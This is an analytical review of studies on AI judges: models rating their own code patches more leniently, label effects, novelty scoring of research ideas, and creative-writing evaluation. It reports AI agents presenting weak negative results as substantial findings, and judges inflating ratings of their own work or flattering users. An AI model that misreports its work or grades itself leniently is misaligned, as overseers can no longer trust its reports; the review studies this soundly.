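When the model rated its own patch in a fresh conversation, with the patch in the user's turn, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. An AUROC of 0.99 means the model misranked about one in 100 random pairs of a working and a failing patch, and 0.89 means it misranked about eleven. When it rated another model's patches in the same formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

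The patch was the same each time, so its quality and style can't explain why the rating changed. The judge also recognised bad patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, so an inability to spot them can't explain the change either.

Adding the same bonus to every patch's rating wouldn't change the AUROC, so the drop shows that failing patches gained more than working ones. Some of this could be a ceiling effect, because a working patch already rated near 10 has little room to rise. Either way, a developer who uses the ratings to catch mistakes will find it harder to spot the bad patches.

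Simply telling a model that it wrote something may have a much smaller effect. In Khullar and colleagues' test with insecure code, such labels typically shifted risk ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues, however, found a clear effect. They paired 40 of each judge's own story selections with 40 selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's.

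The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. The actual source had no significant effect. The label raised scores most for how much the chosen sentences depend on one another (0.57 points) and least for coherence (0.29 points). Originality scores rose by 0.53 points.

Labels had effects of similar size in the two studies, even though the studies seem to disagree about them. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because placing the code in the assistant's turn had a much larger one. A label may also matter more for a story, where the evaluator has no definite flaw to look for.

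Most of the label effect came from judges giving lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Compared with scores given without any label, the "another language model" label lowered scores by an average of 0.28 points over the ten judges, while the "own" label raised them by 0.15. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of work labelled as their own. GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, so comparing the two labels without the unlabelled scores would wrongly suggest that it overrates its own work.

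The effect also appeared with research proposals. Chae and colleagues had the same ten models write 90 proposals, used another model to make the style more uniform, and repeated the experiment. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20. It lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. This pattern looks more like a change in what kind of proposal the judge expects than a general bias toward its own work, which would presumably raise every score. The study doesn't test this explanation.

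### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning before rating didn't remove these biases in two studies. Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's budget for hidden reasoning when it rated insecure code, and found that larger budgets didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias. Chae and colleagues used high reasoning effort for every judge that allowed it, and the labels still changed the scores. They didn't repeat the experiment with low effort, so their result doesn't show whether reasoning makes the bias smaller.

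The evidence on how reasoning affects self-preference is also mixed. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.7 at low effort, 1.5 at medium and 1.6 at high, but the uncertainty was much larger than these differences. Roytburg and colleagues asked five smaller models to reason step by step before choosing an answer. Qwen2.5 14B's excess on MATH500 rose from about −3 to 18 points, but on MMLU the excess fell for all five models. Without the baseline, four of the five would have appeared to grow more biased on MMLU, because they gave a higher probability to their own losing answers.

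### What is left for preference training

None of these experiments compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't rule it out as a cause. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the excess on MMLU may come from persuasive styles that models learn after pretraining, but they don't test this. Preference training isn't enough on its own to cause self-preference, since Llama 3.1 8B is a chat model and had almost no excess on MMLU. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, the excess grew steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising their own text or because their wrong answers are more convincing.

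The bias could also come from the examples that models are trained on, rather than from a reward for being helpful. In Pombal and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when the program came from GPT-5 as when it came from an unrelated model. For its own programs, it was only 6 times as likely. The bias can therefore extend to a related model's work, and it may come from styles or misconceptions that the models share.

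Pombal and colleagues cite a related result from *Preference Leakage* (2025), in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated. A developer could create this bias by training one model on another's answers, even if no rater had ever rewarded praise.

Preference training could play a larger part in self-attribution bias. Recognition and the layout of the conversation may determine when a model rates its own work higher, but they don't explain why it does so. Raters may have rewarded assistants for standing by what they had said. Khullar and colleagues suggest more broadly that training models to behave like coherent agents can distort their evaluations. But pretraining alone could be enough to cause the bias, because people seldom present a solution and then immediately call it worthless. A model trained only to continue text plausibly might therefore defend its own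 patch too.

Training that rewards praise in general explains the label results less well, because it would probably lead models to praise any work they are shown. Instead, the models mostly marked down work labelled as another model's, and they also gave proposals labelled as their own lower marks for feasibility.

Helpfulness training can therefore explain at most a modest amount of self-preference. After correcting for hard questions, the average excess was 2 points on MATH500 and 7 on MMLU, and repeated mistakes, recognition and shared training data could all account for part of that. However, these measures are designed to subtract any leniency a judge shows to all models, so they can't show whether preference training makes judges lenient.

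## How well models judge whether a research idea is new

A test suite can show that a code patch fails, but there is no equivalent test for whether a research idea is new. Judges of novelty have to rely on what they know about earlier work, so their mistakes can come from not knowing that work as easily as from being too generous.

### What counts as new

An idea is new only relative to earlier work, so a claim of novelty is incomplete until it specifies whose knowledge counts, which literature the idea is compared with, and in how much detail the idea is described. For example, a theorem that a student rediscovers is new to the student but not to mathematics.

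The level of detail in the description matters just as much, because it can determine whether any idea counts as new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 9 out of 10 to its idea of adding noise to the training inputs, which is a standard technique when described that way. The same idea might be something no paper had reported if it were described more specifically, as a study of how input noise affects how soon a small network suddenly generalises.

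*Is this Idea Novel?* collects several definitions of novelty from earlier research. Some researchers look for new elements, and others measure how far an idea diverges from the existing literature. A broader definition also accepts familiar elements in a new combination or setting. The paper's own five-point scale combines these views. An idea gets a 1 if all of it already exists, a 2 if it is a minor variation, a 3 if it combines known approaches in new ways or applies them somewhere new, a 4 if it has new aspects, and a 5 if it is highly innovative and may open up new directions.

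An idea's novelty depends on earlier papers, so nobody can judge it from the idea's text alone. The same abstract could be original in 2015 and routine in 2025. Fluent wording can hide this, because machine-learning abstracts follow an easily imitated pattern of describing a limitation of existing methods, introducing a framework with a memorable name, and listing its components.

For *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an abstract on "Spectrum Learning", which treats supervision as a continuous spectrum instead of separate categories. The abstract gave a new name to a combination of existing training methods. A computer science professor who didn't know where it came from called it a "standard, generic and vague combination of standard things".

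### Scores that crowd into the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas with expert novelty scores. The ideas come from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers gave novelty a separate score in those years. A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The model being tested reads this summary, along with the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the original paper cited, and scores the idea's novelty from 1 to 5. Since it receives the relevant literature, a poor search can't explain its mistakes.

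The main measure is the F1 score, which combines two proportions for each category:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the category "not novel", precision is the share of the ideas the judge labels "not novel" that the experts also label that way, and recall is the share of the ideas the experts label "not novel" that the judge also labels that way. The researchers average F1 over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

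GPT-5 had the best average of the seven models, 17.2 out of 100. *Think-Probe-Respond* repeated the test with six mostly newer models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 17.1. The test set has 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas in its five categories. With that distribution, a judge that picked categories at random would average about 18.5, which is higher than both models' scores.

GPT-5's small average error is not evidence of much skill either. It missed by 0.93 points on average, compared with about 1.4 for random guesses, but the models did well on this second measure because they mostly answered 3 or 4. A judge that always answered 3 would miss by only 0.86.

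The models gave too few 1s and too few 5s. If training had simply inflated their verdicts, they should have given too many 5s. A judge that always answers 3 overrates an idea worth 1 by two points and underrates an idea worth 5 by the same amount. The experts' mean was about 3.2, so this judge would be slightly harsh on average.

Some models were clearly lenient on average. Llama 3.3 70B's results are almost exactly what a judge would get by answering 4 every time, which would be 0.8 points above the experts' mean. But the centre seems to have moved down in newer models. All seven models in the original study had a higher F1 on category 4 than on category 3, while five of the six in *Think-Probe-Respond* had a higher F1 on category 3. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of those six at finding minor variations, but it correctly identified none of the 81 ideas in category 4. (At least one figure in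 its row must be a misprint, because the category scores don't produce the stated average.)

An unbiased judge that is bad at recognising novelty would also crowd its scores into the middle. Suppose a judge forms an impression of each idea and wants to keep its squared errors small. If the impressions and the experts' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of r, its best guess is

best guess = mean + r × SD × z

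Here z is the number of standard deviations the impression lies above or below average, and SD is the standard deviation of the experts' scores, about 1.1. If r is 0.3, changing the impression by one standard deviation moves the guess by only about a third of a point. The guess would have to fall below 1.5 to round to 1, which requires an impression more than five standard deviations below average. Even with no tendency to please people, this judge would answer 3 about 80% of the time and 4 most of the rest.

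*Think-Probe-Respond* argues that models have more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. The models' written reasons covered 65–80% of the experts' arguments about what was already known in an idea, and a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations predicted the experts' scores better than the model's own answer did. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models often gave more than twice as many arguments as the experts, which made matches likely, and the classifier was trained on over a thousand expert scores. Its average F1 was still only 20 to 25, not far above random guessing.

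RINoBench therefore mostly shows that models are bad at judging novelty, rating weak ideas too high and strong ones too low. It can't test for self-preference, because people wrote all the papers, or for sycophancy, because no user says what verdict they hope for. The reference scores are also imperfect, because the ICLR reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together. Some low-scoring ideas may have been new but unimportant.

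### Research questions from papers and from models

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than whole projects because they don't specify a method. The team reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also served as judges.

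In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

| Evaluator | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

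The judges' figures exaggerate their preference for GPT-5.5, because it wins if any of its five questions scores above the authors' single question. If a judge scored all six questions at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six, or 83% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's figure. The experts' preference is harder to dismiss, since having the best of five questions should have helped GPT-5.5.

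It is also worth checking how often two evaluators agreed on individual cases, beyond what their overall preferences would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa measures this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini and the first expert agreed on only 22% of the cases. Two evaluators who pick the authors' question 78% and 8% of the time would agree on about 19% by chance, so the kappa for Gemini and this expert is only 0.04. The other three pairings of an expert with a judge also had kappas below 0.1. The judges' choices were therefore almost unrelated to the experts', rather than reliably opposite to them.

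These results don't fit uniform leniency, which would raise both questions' scores without changing their order. The experts didn't score the questions on the judges' scale, so we can't calculate from this comparison how much the judges overrated them, if at all.

Self-preference doesn't explain the results either. In side-by-side comparisons judged by Gemini, Gemini's questions beat the authors' on non-obviousness 69.7% of the time, and DeepSeek's did so 63.9% of the time. When DeepSeek was the judge, the figures were 52.8% and 49.5%. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek was thus only 2.5 percentage points larger when Gemini was judging, and both judges rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own. Gemini had also worded the authors' questions during the reconstruction, so a preference for its own phrasing should have helped the authors.

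The model judges may have used a different standard from the experts. The experts described many of the generated questions as narrow variations on a single earlier paper that only imitate the structure of a research gap. When the researchers changed Gemini's instructions to get broader questions, the mean score Gemini gave its own questions for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46 out of 3. This suggests that Gemini had been treating specific detail as a sign of originality.

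Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that the experts' choices strongly matched the judges' ratings of which question was less tied to one source. Their numbers don't support this very well. The first expert agreed with Gemini's ratings on 72% of cases, but chance alone would give 66%, because both nearly always favoured the authors' question. The second expert agreed on 46%, slightly below chance.

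Measuring the distance from earlier work doesn't solve the problem, because a question can use unfamiliar words and still amount to a small adjustment. By one standard measure of similarity in meaning, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than those from any of the six models, yet the experts found the authors' questions less obvious.

### How a change of prompt changes the verdict

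The verdicts in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* depended heavily on how the researchers set up the judge. They took 154 accepted ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 rejected ones whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated another 154 ideas, given only the research area. The researchers assumed each generated idea was less novel than the accepted paper it was paired with.

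To check this assumption, they gave the professor 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea in every pair and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The check relied on only one expert, but it used cases in which the assumption was most likely to fail.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 had to choose the more novel idea from pairs containing one human idea and one generated idea. It chose the human idea in 93.5% of pairs when the prompt stated that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, but in only 40.9% when the prompt just asked which idea was novel. The two prompts led to different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs, so one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong.

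The statement about reviewers may have led GPT-5.4 to look for the idea that came from a real submission, which isn't quite the same task. The researchers suspected that writing style explained the gap between the prompts and rewrote all the ideas in a common format. The gap then grew to 68 points, so style is unlikely to be the explanation, although an idea's content could still reveal its source.

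The models' verdicts depended just as much on the setup when they judged one idea at a time. The table shows how many ideas two models called novel when given a plain prompt and when used inside two systems built to check novelty. The plain prompt warned against giving credit for trivial combinations. The counts are derived from the F1 scores in the paper.

| Setup | Opus 4.6: human ideas | Opus 4.6: generated ideas | GPT-5.4: human ideas | GPT-5.4: generated ideas |
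|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 124 of 154 | 4 of 154 | 70 of 154 | 0 of 154 |
| AI Scientist's novelty check | 139 of 154 | 54 of 154 | 23 of 154 | 0 of 154 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 139 of 154 | 89 of 154 | 142 of 154 | 117 of 154 |

GPT-5.4 called none of the generated ideas novel when given the plain prompt, but it called about three-quarters of them novel inside the Idea Novelty Checker, which finds and ranks related papers before the model judges the idea. The model was the same in both setups, so training can't explain the difference. The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, labelled all ten ideas novel in the test by Beel and colleagues, but a later version of its novelty check, running on GPT-5.4, rejected 131 of the 154 human ideas. An evaluator can evidently be lenient in one setup and harsh in another, so a single test can't establish that a model is a generous judge of novelty.

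The results from the plain prompt are also some evidence against a general preference for model-written ideas. With that prompt, Opus 4.6 called about 32 of the 145 rejected human submissions novel, but only four of the 154 ideas generated by another Anthropic model.

Sonnet 4.5 was the least accurate judge of pairs that contained its own ideas, but this reflects indecision more than favouritism. It chose the human idea in only 40% of these pairs and its own in 25%. It was undecided in the other 35%, usually because its answer changed with the order of the ideas. GPT-5.1 chose Sonnet's idea more often than Sonnet did, in 30% of the pairs.

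A more thorough search didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web without limit, scored 11 points lower on average F1 than Opus 4.6 did with just five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. In some cases where search results made GPT-5.4 reject a good idea, they had led it to judge the idea's components separately. It matched each component to a different paper and concluded that the whole was a simple synthesis, although the reviewers had praised the combination.

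Claims that one idea generator is more creative than another are also unstable. When Sonnet 4.5 compared Opus 4.5's ideas with its own, it preferred Opus's ideas in 38% of pairs with one prompt and 67% with another, so a developer could report either figure in good faith.

### Agents that assess their own research

An autonomous agent must repeatedly judge its own ideas to decide whether a project is good enough to continue or publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing resources and $3,000 for calls to the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

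The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected less to originality, which scored 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, than to poorly justified data and experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that agents had written the papers and they had answered the same questions themselves, but scores this low leave little doubt about the outcome.

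The agents sent their drafts to a second agent and to outside reviewing tools, and over dozens of rounds of revision the self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with hours left and less than half of the money spent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

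The reviews were harsh enough, but the agents couldn't turn them into better research, so leniency isn't the main explanation. Kirgis and colleagues describe this partly as poor judgement about what makes a paper publishable. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A model can thus criticise a paper in a review and still overstate its results when writing it. Researchers usually argue for the importance of their work in their papers, so the agents may have picked up this habit from papers in their training data, without being rewarded for pleasing anyone.

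The study covers only two papers, which is too few to show how common these failures are. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared, so the problems are less likely to be specific to one model or set of tools. The study doesn't test self-preference, because the agents didn't review comparable papers by anyone else.

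### When the idea belongs to the user

None of these tests includes a user who hopes for a particular answer. In ordinary conversation, the person who asks whether an idea is new has usually just thought of it. Naveed and Fain found that a claim of authorship made a model's feedback more positive in 80% of comparisons, so a model may judge an idea's novelty more generously in conversation than on a benchmark.

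How much a favourable verdict should impress the user depends on how often the judge says the same about old ideas. Let p be the probability that the idea is new before anyone asks, h the share of new ideas that the judge calls novel, and f the share of old ideas that it calls novel. By Bayes' rule,

P(new, given a verdict of "novel") = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

With the plain prompt, Opus 4.6 called 81% of the novel human ideas and 3% of the generated ideas novel. Inside the Idea Novelty Checker, the same model called 90% and 58% novel. At those rates, if 5% of a person's ideas were new, a verdict of "novel" would raise the probability that an idea was new from 5% to about 62% with the plain prompt, but only to about 8% with the Idea Novelty Checker.

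Sycophancy would make the verdict even less informative. If the model called 95% of ideas novel whenever the user seemed excited, whether or not the ideas were new, the probability would stay at 5%. Asking again with the same enthusiasm wouldn't help.

These figures are only illustrative, because users' ideas differ from both conference submissions and ideas a model generated from the name of a research area. An amateur's idea may also fall outside the fields the judge model covers well. A favourable verdict might then result from missing information about earlier work, and the user couldn't easily distinguish it from flattery.

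### How far experts agree

All of these comparisons treat expert opinion as the reference, but experts often disagree about novelty. RINoBench includes only submissions whose technical and empirical novelty scores differed by at most one point, both from each other and between reviewers. Only 3,535 of the 6,410 submissions met this condition. The other 45% may not all reflect disagreement between reviewers, because some may have been technically new but empirically routine.

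In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 60% of the cases. Chance would produce about 49% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.21. That is low, but higher than the kappa of 0.09 between the two model judges.

Decisions about whole papers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter of the decisions, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts.

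This disagreement limits how well any judge can appear to do. If half of the variation in reviewers' scores is subjective, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5. A judge that knew exactly what reviewers agree on would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with a single reviewer. Averaging three reviewers' scores raises this limit to about 0.87. Novelty scores may be more or less consistent than overall scores, but a judge's correlation with reviewers should be compared with a limit of this kind rather than with 1.

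Random disagreement among reviewers can also make a judge look biased. An idea that received the lowest possible score from three reviewers was probably somewhat unlucky with its reviewers, and an idea with the highest score was probably lucky, so even an accurate judge would seem too generous to the first and too harsh to the second. This effect may account for some of the errors on RINoBench, though the filter for agreement should have reduced it. It can't explain why most models almost never answered 1 or 5, because they didn't see the reviewers' scores.

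## How models judge originality in creative writing

Someone can disprove a claim that a research idea is new by finding an earlier paper that contains it. This rarely works for stories, because most share a premise with older ones and readers may still find them original for the narrator's voice or an unexpected ending.

Researchers have tried searching anyway. A measure called the Creativity Index looks up a text's phrases in a huge collection of web text. For each phrase length L from 5 to 12 words, it calculates

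uniqueness(L) = words that are in no matching phrase of L or more words / all words

and adds up the results. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared this index with readers' ratings of 200 stories and found a correlation of only 0.07 with creativity. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the index separated human film plots from model-written ones, with averages of 0.72 and 0.53, but gave accepted and rejected research papers the same average. It detects unusual wording, and a writer can put a stale idea into words that nobody has used before.

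That leaves readers as the standard, and they disagree. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno reanalysed five sets of ratings. Business students preferred the model-written text in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two groups of literary experts in 13% and 2%. The texts also differed, so the readers don't account for the whole gap. The business students read film synopses written by a small model and by ordinary writers, while the second group of experts compared model stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

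### Full marks for every model story

Tutone and colleagues had people and a model rate the same 200 stories. Half were human stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from one another's premises. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half, 20 stories each, from other premises on the forum. 115 volunteers gave 441 sets of ratings, about two per story, scoring each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each dimension in a separate conversation. Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew who had written a story.

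| Mean score | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers saw a significant difference on only two dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the models. The judge scored the model stories higher on all 11 dimensions. On six of them, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every model story full marks.

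Llama wrote none of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call self-preference can't come from Llama recognising its own work. There was also no user whose attitude it could follow, as models do when they comment on poems.

Most of the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' reflects leniency towards human and model stories alike. On originality, the judge scored human stories 1.55 points higher than the readers did and model stories 1.82 points higher, a difference of 0.27 points in the models' favor. On overall creativity, it scored human stories 1.74 points higher and model stories 1.73 points higher, so the models had no advantage.

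However, the judge's preference may be larger than the scores show, because it couldn't give any story more than a 5. Every model story got full marks on six dimensions, so those scores couldn't be correlated with anything else, and the researchers had to leave them out when they analysed the model stories separately. A developer who used this judge to compare GPT-5.2 with Mistral Large 3 would get equal scores for originality, which can't show which model is better. The 100 human stories also scored close to the maximum, with an average of 4.90 for creativity.

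The researchers also checked whether the judge and the readers ranked the human stories in a similar order, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

with a correction for ties. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With about two ratings per story, the readers' averages are noisy, which would keep tau low even for a good judge. But the judge also seemed to mean something different by "creativity". Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, while the readers' were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. The judge even tended to give higher originality scores to stories with lower perplexity, which are the more predictable ones.

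Part of the leniency may come from differences in the instructions. For the readers, a 5 meant "excellent", while the judge's prompt defined it as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality and asked for a supporting excerpt. A merely decent story can contain clear evidence of originality. Translation also complicates the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human stories, and many readers presumably read the Italian versions, since 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers.

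The choice of judge probably matters too. Llama 3.3 70B was also lenient on research ideas, but other models have been much stricter about creative work and generally don't give it full marks. Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate 150 human-written film plots and 150 model-written ones, and the human plots scored higher, at 2.69 against 2.02. Only three plots, all written by people, received at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated most responses a 2 for originality and rarely gave a 5.

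### When elaborate wording raises the score

A judge that rewards detail may mistake a well-developed answer for an original one. Researchers can test this by changing an answer's wording while keeping its idea, which is easiest with short answers. The usual task is to list unusual uses for an everyday object. For a shoe, one model gave its idea in three words, "Portable Zen Garden", then added detail by describing the sand, the pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks.

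Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, collected answers from seven models and 30 people and scored them with four automated tools. They then reworded the models' answers to make them less verbose while keeping the core ideas. They report the models' advantage in originality as Cohen's d:

d = (models' mean − people's mean) / standard deviation

After rewording, the median d fell from 1.46 to 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer beat about 93% of the human answers before rewording and about 79% after. Wording thus accounted for a little under half of the model answers' advantage. The rest could reflect better ideas, or traces of style that remained after rewording.

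Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, used ratings from two trained people as a reference. The dataset was 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, from 81 students and 81 separate chats with GPT-4o. Three automated scorers rated each full answer and then only its core idea. One was GPT-4o itself, and the other two, CLAUS and OCSAI, are models trained to predict human originality ratings. The students' figures below are simple averages of the study's more creative and less creative halves.

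| Scorer | GPT-4o's full answers | Students' full answers | GPT-4o's core ideas | Students' core ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 1.99 | 2.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for GPT-4o's answers disappeared once they removed the elaboration, because the more creative students then scored higher. But they selected those students using each scorer's own ratings, which biases the comparison in the students' favour. When all the students were included, GPT-4o rated the students' answers above its own and CLAUS rated the two about equally, but OCSAI still favoured GPT-4o's answers by about two-thirds as much as before. This fits an earlier finding they cite, by Arora and colleagues, that OCSAI still rated models' core ideas as more original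 than people's.

GPT-4o scored its own answers 1.43 points lower when the details were removed, so its high scores mostly reflected how it had presented its ideas, not the ideas themselves. Human raters scored only the full answers, so nobody knows how much their scores would have fallen without the details.

CLAUS is a text-reading network trained on 136,621 answers with human originality ratings. It isn't a chat assistant, so a reward for pleasing users can't explain why it favoured elaborate answers. This bias may come from the ratings, if people with good ideas also tended to describe them in more detail.

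These results don't apply directly to fiction. Wording makes it harder to measure the ideas in a list of uses for a shoe, but it is part of what readers judge in a story. Rewriting a story as a plain summary would remove much of what could make it original. The better test for fiction is to keep the content fixed and ask readers which version is better written.

### Expert and lay readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) ran this kind of test in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200–450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Each writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned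 a separate version of GPT-4o on that author's books.

The same writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 lay readers. Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair of passages without knowing that one came from a model, and the majority in each group decided which was better written.

| Pairs in which the majority preferred the model's passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
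|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The paper's abstract says lay readers consistently preferred the models' writing, but its results section reports no clear preference in the prompted condition. With 150 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 would occur about one time in six even if lay readers had no preference. The contrast with the experts is much more certain, and since both groups read the same passages, differences in the texts can't explain it.

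The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and marked passages down for over-explanation. One lay reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. But one expert said in a later interview that they had looked mainly for readability.

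The study measured the quality of imitations, not originality, and its models are from 2024. Still, it shows how a reward model could match its raters' preferences and mislead everyone else. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched the lay majorities would give the prompted models' passages 0.24 more reward than the human ones, while one that matched the experts would give them 1.56 less. With the optimisation strength of 4 used in the earlier examples, a model that initially used both styles equally often would use the prompted models' style 72% of the time after training on the lay reward, and less than 1% of the time after training on the expert reward. The real effects would be smaller, because majority votes exaggerate individual preferences. Testing the lay reward model on new choices by lay readers would not reveal a problem.

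Actual reward models may not follow human preferences so closely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models, which output a single score, agreed with human preferences only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those that reasoned first did much better. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on Reddit users' preferences predicted such preferences better than any untrained judge, but they disagreed with people on 40% of newly generated pairs. Inconsistent human ratings may explain some of this disagreement. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, agreement beyond chance was only 0.07–0.22 among lay readers, compared with 0.41–0.67 among experts judging quality, so a reward model trained on lay readers' choices would have few consistent preferences to learn.

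### Bias or a choice of standard

Whether a judge overrates a story depends on whose opinion it is compared with. A judge that prefers smooth, readable prose could match lay readers exactly and still rate stories far higher than the experts would. The experts agree with each other more than lay readers do, which makes them a steadier reference, but people who studied in similar programmes may agree because they learned the same taste.

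The right standard can depend on the purpose of the judgement. The lay standard suits someone who wants to entertain a wide audience, but its verdict would be too generous for someone who asks whether a story is ready for a literary magazine. That writer could not tell which standard the model had applied.

A model may also judge originality by a standard of its own. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 criteria that people use when they judge creativity. Each model had its own pattern of ratings, and on average they considered only 17 of the criteria important. The models' scores for 1,103 ideas, mostly about workplace problems and saving water, correlated with trained people's scores at 0.41 to 0.52. Replacing one judge with another therefore changes the standard,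 even if the instructions stay the same.

Some results show bias by any standard. Tutone and colleagues' readers, who ranged from professors to people outside academia, gave the model stories an average of 3.18 for originality. If a judge gives all 100 stories a 5, sharing the taste of lay readers rather than experts doesn't explain its scores.

None of these studies shows that preference training is responsible. Tutone and colleagues didn't compare their judge with its base version. The closest evidence is earlier work, cited by Marco and colleagues, in which RLHF lowered the Creativity Index of models' text by about 30%. Preference training may therefore make models write in more familiar phrases, but this result doesn't show that it makes them overrate such writing.

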